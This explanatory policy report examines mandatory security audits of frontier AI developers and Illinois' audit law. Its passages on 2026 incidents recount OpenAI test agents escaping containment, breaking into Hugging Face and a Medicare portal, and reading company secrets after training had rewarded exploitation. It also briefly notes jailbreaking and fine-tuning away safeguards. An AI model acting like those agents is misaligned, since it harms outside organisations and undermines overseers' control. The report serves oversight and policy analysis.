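# Government-required security audits of large language model developers: what they would cover

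## What is a security audit of a language model developer?

A security audit of a large language model developer is a systematic outside check of how the company protects its models, data and systems. The auditor compares the company's practices with a stated standard and has access to evidence that the public cannot see. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and AI agents; they produce text, computer code and instructions to other software. Here, a developer is a company that trains such models, not one that only builds products on another company's model. The rules that governments have passed or drafted deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability.

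By early 2024, some respondents to a consultation by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wanted mandatory audits or mandatory red-teaming (attacking a model with permission to find its weaknesses) for models that might have dangerous capabilities (NTIA, *Required Evaluations*, 2024). One respondent, the research organisation GovAI, wanted developers to commission outside audits of both the model and the company's governance, before and after release. Legislators have since taken up the idea in several forms, and they do not all use its terms in the same way.

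### How a developer makes, stores and serves a model

Training begins with text, which software splits into trillions of word fragments called tokens. The model starts as a mathematical structure, called its architecture, filled with adjustable numbers. Computers run examples through this structure and adjust the numbers to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The final numbers are the model weights. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter on how these models work, explains that the weights determine what the model produces for any given input.

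The weights are stored as a very large file. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, reported that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage. The developer keeps the file on its own or rented servers, usually with checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from earlier stages of training. Customers of a closed model never receive the file. They send a request through a web page or an application programming interface (API), and the servers run the model and return only the answer. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND points out that guarding a particular copy then has no further value.

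RAND singled out the weights as what a thief would most want because running a model costs far less than building one of equal quality. Building one requires data, skilled staff and a huge amount of computing. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, and the models are now obsolete.

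Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. The developer of a closed model can monitor customers' use and cut them off. NTIA notes that once the weights are out, the developer can't withdraw access or moderate use, and hostile users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data).

Concentrating on the weights is also practical because most employees and customers need only the model's answers, not the weights file itself. A developer can therefore place the file behind interfaces that resist copying. An architecture is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

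*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, argues that techniques and design know-how are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms, so a rival who learned the methods could skip years of work. This knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and it can leak in a casual conversation. The study is compatible with the earlier one, since it treats protection of the weights as the base on which a company adds further measures. But an auditor who examined only the servers that hold the weights would miss much of what a competitor might want.

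### Three meanings of "security"

In audit proposals, "security" refers to three different tasks: protecting the developer's assets, preventing misuse by customers, and containing the model itself. A developer can do well at one of these and badly at another.

Asset protection, the sense of security most familiar from ordinary computing, means keeping criminals, spies and disloyal employees from copying or altering the weights, code, research and customer data. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A developer whose model leaks may have done well at preventing misuse by training the model to refuse every dangerous request, but it has failed to prevent theft, and whoever holds the copy can train the refusals away.

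Misuse prevention is the developer's effort to stop paying customers from using the model to, say, carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon. Even perfect protection of the weights is not enough, because customers can get around safeguards without a copy of the weights. According to NTIA, users of closed models do this with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's API. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed protections from GPT-4 by fine-tuning.

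Containment means stopping the model from entering systems that its developer did not intend it to reach. The problem has grown with agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own and can operate other software. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites. The paper mentions no theft of OpenAI's weights and no malicious customer. An auditor could therefore have rated OpenAI well on protecting its weights and preventing misuse by customers, yet missed the weakness in containment.

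The three tasks share some tools. Disconnecting a network from the internet hinders both a thief and a straying AI agent, and access logs help to catch both. But attackers start from different places, so a barrier that keeps outsiders away from the weights may do nothing to stop a model that already runs inside it with permission to execute code.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for outside audits of developers, draws similar lines. It lists four categories of risk: information security, intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Asset protection corresponds to information security, while containment falls under unintended behaviour. The glossary places misuse under "safety" and defines "security" broadly enough to include outsiders who hijack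 a model to cause harm. A law requiring an audit of "information security" in the paper's sense could therefore leave out an escape like the Hugging Face one, whereas a law requiring an audit of "safety and security" would probably include it.

### Audit, evaluation, verification, inspection and certification

Professional assessors distinguish between these five words, which overlap in everyday speech. In the table below, the definitions of audit, inspection and verification follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two international standards bodies' vocabulary for showing whether something meets stated requirements. The definition of evaluation comes from Brundage and colleagues. The definition of certification is the ISO/IEC wording quoted in *What is certification?* (2021) by IAF, which was the international association of accreditation bodies until it closed in January 2026.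 The examples are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | What it might look like at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or a company | Counting how often a model complies with harmful requests |
| Verification | Confirming with objective evidence that a claim about past events or results is true | Comparing access records with the statement that only twenty employees can read the weights |
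| Inspection | Examining an object and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | Checking the locks, cameras and cabling of a server room against a specification |
| Audit | Obtaining relevant information and judging objectively how far an object meets requirements that someone fixed beforehand | Reviewing policies, records, staff interviews and test results against a security standard |
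| Certification | A third party's formal statement that an object meets the requirements | Issuing a certificate for information security management under the standard ISO/IEC 27001 |

An audit ends in a judgement about whether requirements are met, whereas an evaluation can end in a number alone. The judgement may be unfavourable. An audit can lead to certification, in which the auditor, or a separate body that relies on the auditor's work, signs a statement that the requirements are met. In the ISO/IEC wording that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, such a statement gives assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

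In an older usage found in US government documents, "certification" means the assessment itself, which can mislead a reader. Several of the definitions in NIST's *certification*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the word this way. The assessor determines whether the organisation has correctly implemented a system's security controls (its individual protective measures), and whether those controls operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. These are still good questions for any security audit. For example, a developer may have a properly installed alarm system that doesn't produce the desired outcome because nobody responds to it.

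Researchers also use "audit" loosely. Goyal and colleagues apply it to experiments in which a small neural network tries to detect lies in the replies of four language models. In Brundage and colleagues' terminology, these experiments would be model evaluations, and they would provide little evidence about whether anyone could steal the models' weights.

### Claims and standards

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a sound test of one component can give a false picture of the organisation as a whole. This definition is broader than a security audit, which would cover only some of the risks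 they list. They designed it for developers who keep their model weights closed.

Verifying a developer's security claims and assessing its security against an outside standard can lead to opposite results. Suppose a developer states in its frontier AI framework, the document that describes how it manages severe risks, that two employees must approve every request to read the model's weights. To verify the claim, an auditor could check six months of requests for any that went through with only one approval. To judge whether two approvals are enough against a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the approval software, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as RAND's scale of five security levels, which grades developers by how capable an attacker they can withstand. A developer that promises little can pass the verification and still fall far below the standard, while one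 that exaggerates can fail the verification despite having better protection than its competitors.

Brundage and colleagues include the developer's own stated policies among the standards for the evaluation, along with regulations and industry best practice. If the law sets no further requirements, the developer is in effect audited against standards it wrote itself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing needs meaningful standards, and they wrote that auditing in the full sense they describe did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

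Accountants make a related distinction based on who does the measuring. The New Zealand External Reporting Board's version of an international assurance standard (XRB, 2014) separates attestation engagements from direct engagements. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, typically the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. An auditor of a language model developer could therefore either review the company's own report on its defences or examine the defences directly.

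### First, second and third parties

ISO and IEC classify checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check is done by the company itself or by an outsider acting on its behalf and under its control, such as a consultant hired to carry out an internal audit. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a customer or a government purchasing office. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

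ISO/IEC count regulators that enforce product legislation for consumers and the public among the organisations that represent users, so an inspection by such a regulator is a second-party check. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, applying it to tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that examine frontier models. A bill that requires a "third-party" audit therefore needs to specify whether a government team would qualify.

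A third-party auditor can still have reasons to please the company it audits. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, including freedom from conflicts of interest. Under these definitions, an audit firm that earns most of its income from one developer might be independent but not impartial.

### The four parts of an audit

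An audit, whoever performs it, needs a subject, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion addressed to someone. This condenses the account in *The five elements*, a guide by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

The subject must be identifiable, and different assessors must be able to measure it consistently. "The company's security" is too vague, but "access to the weights of all models in commercial use between January and June" is specific enough. The criterion may come from a law, or the parties may design it for particular readers, but ICAEW expects it to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor could not measure a company against a promise to "take security seriously". The evidence must be sufficient for the degree of confidence the auditor expresses, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for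 this.

ICAEW requires the conclusion to have at least one intended reader other than the party responsible for what is being checked. That reader can be inside the same company, as when a board commissions a check on its managers. When a government requires the audit, the obvious reader is a regulator. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators, and would give the public a summary or a redacted version.

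The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach appears to have lacked one part of an audit, a standard to measure OpenAI against. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at the company's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The investigation had a subject, some evidence and an audience beyond the company, but Goyal and colleagues mention no standard. Without one, the researchers could describe what the agents had done but could not determine whether OpenAI had met a requirement.

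## Why would a government require one, and what is said against it?

A developer can hire a security auditor without any law obliging it to. People who want governments to make audits compulsory therefore have to show why developers would otherwise do too little. Their case rests on four claims, and evidence could count against any of them:

- Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, harms people outside the company, so the company spends less on prevention than the public would want.
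- A company that slows down to improve its security loses ground to rivals that do not.
- Outsiders cannot check a company's statements about its security, because the evidence is confidential.
- A company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

### Who pays when security fails

A company deciding whether to buy a security control compares the price with its own expected losses. Suppose a control costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $50 million, the control saves it $5 million a year on average, which is less than the price. If the theft would also cost other people $1 billion, the control prevents $105 million of expected harm a year, and the public would want the company to buy it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues,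 2025), argues along these lines that companies may lack sufficient incentive to prevent breaches that mostly hurt others.

Nobody knows how large the harm to others would be. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2025 statement by the developer Anthropic that it could not rule out its latest model helping someone develop biological weapons. They also acknowledge that, unlike in nuclear energy, there is little precedent for a private developer's security failure causing serious harm to society. There is also little record of model weights being stolen. RAND's earlier study counted only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, and Mitch and colleagues discuss theft as a risk that might justify regulation rather than as something that has happened repeatedly. Better evidence that outsiders are harmed when a developer loses control of its models comes mainly from two incidents at OpenAI in the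 summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had intentionally not enabled safeguards during the test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's environment at Modal Labs, another technology company, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name. Agents also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

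OpenAI had received warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, because it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

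The other incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in an internal test got around a block on some information in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, four weeks later, using an email address meant for tip-offs from the public.

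The table shows the two sequences side by side. The date OpenAI notified Hugging Face comes from Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | Attack begins 8 July and peaks 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as the cause | 20 July | By 12 August |
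| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. In each case the developer was running the tests for its own purposes, and the organisations whose systems its agents entered had not consented.

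### What could an earlier audit have revealed?

An auditor who visited OpenAI in the first week of July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, and had access to its internal records could have found the team's observations in May, the alert of 27 June, and the decision to let the test continue. These would have supported a finding that OpenAI's test environment did not isolate its agents and that staff had no effective way to stop a test that went wrong. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

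Fewer than seven weeks passed between the first of these warnings and the attack, so an auditor who came once a year would probably have arrived too early or too late to see them. But some of the weaknesses did not depend on the date. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and an auditor could have looked for that weakness by asking who receives alerts and who has the authority to halt a test. An auditor in June could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face or promised to find every unknown software flaw that the agents might exploit.

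The auditor would also have needed to examine containment. Even then, the audit might have ignored training, because security auditors don't usually read training records. Axios reports that OpenAI later found it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for exploiting their surroundings. This probably reinforced the behaviour.

The Medicare breach would have been much harder to find. OpenAI discovered it while searching billions of agent runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The review now costs more than US$500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 processors to examine some 50 petabytes of data. An outside auditor who sampled a few hundred runs in July would almost certainly have missed the one that mattered. But the auditor could have asked whether OpenAI was searching its old test records for break-ins at all. The answer would have been informative, because the company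 has had to extend the review back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

An audit after 12 August could have made a difference, because an auditor who asked for a list of known incidents would have seen that OpenAI had recorded a break-in at a government website and had not told the government. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

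### Competition, secrecy and voluntary promises

Mitch and colleagues describe how competition could cause a "race to the bottom", in which each developer neglects security because it expects its rivals to do the same. They cite former employees of leading developers who described a lax approach to security, driven by a desire not to slow progress. A *New York Times* article of September 2026 described OpenAI staff who had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and executives who brushed the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both sources rely on employees, who may see only part of a company's reasoning, but in both the employees say the motive was to avoid delays.

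Developers could try to escape the race by agreeing to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace that month, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Within days, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Whatever the courts decide, a legal requirement has the practical advantage of binding all competitors at once without any agreement between them.

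The two incidents also support the claim that outsiders cannot check a developer's security for themselves. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in but did not know who. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email. Even when OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Forlini reports, it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the decision of 27 June, which matter most for judging the company's management.

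The evidence that developers will abandon their promises is weaker. Mitch and colleagues observe that several developers have published security frameworks, but that these are not legally binding and differ in their thresholds and protections. Nothing guarantees that a company will follow its own policy if better security conflicts with its commercial interests. This argument is about what could happen. A list of broken commitments would make it more persuasive, but outsiders would struggle to compile one without the access an audit provides.

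On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies, and for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. The organisations included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories argued that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were following best practice or even their own commitments. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

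The signatories wrote mostly about auditing models, which would not be enough to address their own complaint. Someone who tests only a finished model won't learn that staff ignored an alert while the model was in development. The signatories also asked for independent evaluation of "AI development", but a legislator would need to define that phrase. The summer's incidents show that developers can lose control of their agents without noticing. The signatories claimed the incidents made it clear that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks, but the damage was far from catastrophic.

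### Don't developers already guard their property?

Opponents of a mandate can argue that developers already have good reason to prevent theft, because their models are very expensive to build and a leak would embarrass them in front of customers and investors. They can add that leading developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves without government help. Mitch and colleagues set out this argument before disputing it.

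This argument is good for theft by competitors. It is less convincing for foreign intelligence services, because defending against them costs far more and much of the benefit goes to the public. It hardly applies to containment. OpenAI lost no property when its agent entered the Medicare portal, and its main costs came after it disclosed the breach. The Hugging Face attack raises a different doubt, because the same agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read its secrets, which the company had every reason to prevent. An audit might help here even if incentives are perfect, by revealing weaknesses that managers would gladly have fixed.

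### Would audits cost too much and slow the work?

Audits take up the time of engineers who could be building models, and developers pay more if the auditor demands expensive changes. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow even rich developers and help foreign competitors, such as those in China, that might not face similar rules. They rate a compulsory government scheme as the most burdensome of the four approaches they compare. Their evidence about the burden is limited because they interviewed only 17 people, relatively few of whom were current employees of AI developers.

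Security failures also cost money and delay work. OpenAI's search for past incidents costs US$500,000 a day, or about US$15 million a month, and the company paused training of its most capable models in September. Supporters of audits can fairly ask whether regular checks would have been cheaper, but the comparison proves little by itself because nobody can say how much of the expense and delay an audit would have prevented.

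Mitch and colleagues would limit the burden by matching the checks to the risk. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could also adapt its demands to each company, which would be impossible in an industry with thousands of firms.

### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. He has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If an audit costs $5 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but the cost may keep a start-up out of the market. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that hurt them less than their challengers. OpenAI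 told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome compulsory incident reporting, and a sceptic like Ferguson could see self-interest in such offers, whether or not the rule is a good one.

A law can exempt small developers. In an illustrative scheme by Mitch and colleagues, a developer's obligations depend on how many elementary calculations it used to train a model. Below 10<sup>23</sup>, the developer would certify its own compliance. Between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, it would undergo yearly audits, and above that it would face regular audits and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) by government teams. This would protect the smallest companies, but the middle group spans a thousandfold range of computation, so many developers well behind the leaders would still pay for an audit every year. A legislator who took Ferguson's warning seriously could limit compulsory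 audits to the top group.

Ferguson has opened an investigation into several of the companies and has said, as Trump has, that the government will strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct. Punishing a company after it causes harm is a real alternative to auditing it beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it and can choose the cheapest way to do so.

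Australia is considering both approaches. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One suggestion is a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. The two approaches complement each other, because the threat of punishment deters little if the victim might never discover the breach, and no company could pay for a disaster that cost more than its assets.

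### Is it too early to set standards?

An audit needs a standard, and Mitch and colleagues describe security standards for AI as underdeveloped. Developers' published frameworks draw on a mix of sources, including general rules for computer security and RAND's own study of weight protection. If legislators wrote detailed requirements now, companies might have to spend years on measures that no longer matter. There may also be too few people able to judge the results. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to Australia's plans by asking who would do the testing and how anyone would know that they were competent.

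Mitch and colleagues reply that a law need not specify every measure. It could require some basic controls and otherwise state the result a developer must achieve, such as preventing a capable foreign government from copying its model weights. The developer could then change its methods as technology changes. But this leaves the hardest judgement to the auditor, who has to estimate whether such a government would succeed because they can't observe it.

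The objection is weaker for ordinary management failures. An auditor needs no new science to check whether a company investigates alerts, stops dangerous tests and informs the people it has harmed. Kwon himself described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". Governments could begin with these basic duties and add defences against foreign intelligence services once better standards exist, but this would delay the protection for which the market-failure argument is strongest.

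### Why not let the companies police themselves?

President Trump prefers what he has called "tremendous self-policing" to sweeping federal legislation, and his administration wants to avoid hindering the industry's growth. The argument for self-policing is that developers understand their systems better than any regulator and can change their practices within days. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it said it had held back its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Efforts in Congress to pass binding safeguards stalled that month, as Lau and colleagues report, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

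But OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and it can decide when to resume. The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September includes outside auditors but no formal enforcement. The White House therefore accepts that outside auditors can be useful, but disagrees with the coalition about whether a company should be free to refuse them or ignore their findings.

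### When does RAND think government should step in?

Mitch and colleagues say the case for government requirements depends on how much harm advanced AI could do and whether market incentives are enough to prevent it. If policymakers expect catastrophic risks comparable to those of nuclear power, strict government standards enforced by audits, inspections and penalties may be justified. If they expect less serious harm, an industry certification scheme or voluntary cooperation may be more appropriate. A government also has reason to demand security from companies that sell it AI models, because a compromised model could mislead the officials who rely on it. It could do this through its purchasing rules, which would bind only the developers that want to sell to it.

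One group of researchers judges that a compulsory scheme would achieve the highest security and the most compliance, at the greatest cost to industry. They base this opinion on interviews and comparisons with other regulated industries, but found too little public data on the security of companies in those industries to determine which kind of scheme protects best.

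## What do the laws already passed require?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California and New York require largely the same companies to publish how they manage severe risks, but neither state requires an audit. The European Union requires adequate cybersecurity and leaves it to regulators to investigate. None of these laws requires an audit of security alone. The Illinois audit covers security along with other subjects, and how much of it concerns security depends mostly on what the developer has promised.

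### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois, and when?

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but the difference does not affect any of the law's duties.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large frontier developers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> elementary calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a *large* one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

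The revenue test protects small companies, which partly answers the worry that safety rules shield the industry's leaders from competition. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models without having to undergo an audit, even though thieves would want its weights as much as those of a company with high revenue.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start later:

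| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Large developers file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. Developers publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have a published frontier AI framework and follow it. They must also hire an auditor every year. |
| 1 January 2029 | The state's emergency management agency publishes its first annual report on incidents. |

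A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. If its revenue first passed $500 million during 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029, and the duty would apply from about the start of April.

The first public report may come later than these dates suggest. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that hired an auditor in the autumn of 2028 could argue that it had complied for that year, even if the report arrived in 2029.

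### What must the auditor assess?

Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the auditor examines whether the company has complied with Section 10 and does not have to test a model. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law differently, as requiring third-party audits of AI models.

Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,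 or escaping human control.

The same section of the law covers the transparency reports, regular summaries to the state about risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and a ban on misleading statements about these risks, so the auditor would check all of these. The duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a developer could break them and still receive a favourable report.

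The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend how the company could better ensure compliance. The report also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

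The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially". Suppose a framework promises that two employees will approve every request to read the weights, and the auditor finds that three of 2,000 requests lacked this approval. If the three were scattered clerical errors, the auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance. But if one engineer made all three requests on the same night, they might be a theft in progress, and the auditor could reasonably decide that the company had not substantially complied. Whatever the auditor decides, the requests from that night would almost certainly count as a material deviation, so the report would have to include them.

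### How does security come into the audit?

The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover. The seventh, the only one that mentions cybersecurity, is the company's cybersecurity practices to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This corresponds to the first of the three meanings of security, protecting the developer's assets.

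The word "unreleased" is ambiguous, because most leading models are available to customers while their weights stay on the developer's servers. If it describes the model, the clause protects the weights only until the model launches, and the audit would not cover the weights behind a popular chatbot. If it describes the weights, the clause protects them until the developer publishes them. The second reading seems better, because the Act defines "model weight" as a separate term and uses a different word, "deploy", for making a model available. It would also be odd to stop protecting the weights just when their value becomes obvious. But a developer could write its framework around the first, narrower reading, and the auditor would have to decide whether to object.

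On either reading, the clause leaves out source code, customer data and the research methods that RAND counts among a developer's most valuable property. It covers modifying or transferring weights, but not an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own computers without copying anything.

The other two meanings of security fall under different topics in the framework. A framework must describe the company's measures against catastrophic risks, which would include safeguards against customers who want help with a biological weapon. It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor could examine containment under this last topic.

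If the Act had applied to OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026, an auditor's findings could have depended on what OpenAI's framework promised. If the framework had promised to stop any internal test in which agents reached the internet without permission, the auditor could have treated the decision on 27 June to let the test continue as a deviation. If it had promised only to "monitor" internal tests, there might have been no deviation. OpenAI could also have argued that a break-in at a health statistics portal was far below the threshold of catastrophic risk and therefore outside the framework. The best reply would be that the same lack of containment could let a more capable agent do much more damage.

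The reporting duty is even less likely to have applied. Under the Act, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and no one was hurt, the developer would usually have no duty under this Act to tell Illinois.

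### Could a developer with weak security pass?

The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. It does not set a minimum level of protection for model weights or specify any attacker that the developer must be able to withstand.

Suppose one company promises only that each year a manager will review the list of staff who can access its weights, and does so on time. Another promises to disconnect the servers that hold its weights from the internet, but leaves one connected for a month. The first company has complied, while the second must publish its deviation in some form and may have to pay a penalty, even though its weights are probably much safer than the first company's.

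Several provisions make it harder for a company to promise very little. The developer must publish its framework, so customers, journalists and rivals can compare it with others. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a promise just before an audit. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, and an auditor might find that a framework that ignored all of these did not meet Section 10. A company that claimed excellent security while doing almost nothing would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

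These limits may be enough to prevent an empty framework but would do little about a mediocre one, because the auditor's recommendations concern how the company ensures compliance with Section 10, not whether its defences are good enough. The Act doesn't forbid an auditor from giving an opinion on the defences, but no developer has to pay for one.

### What may the auditor see, and what may everyone else?

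The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. These rules are sensible because sensitive documents, such as network diagrams, could be stolen from an auditor's laptop. But a developer could also make the rules so strict that the auditor struggles to support a finding. The Act requires access to "materials" but does not expressly mention interviews with staff or tests on live systems, so the auditor would need to arrange these in the contract or argue that good auditing practice requires them.

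Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but the Act does not specifically require expertise in computer security. A firm that knew how to test whether a chatbot helps with bomb-making, but had never examined a data centre, might claim to qualify.

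Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Developers can most easily justify redacting findings about security. For example, a reader might learn that the auditor found two material deviations in the protection of model weights, but not what they were.

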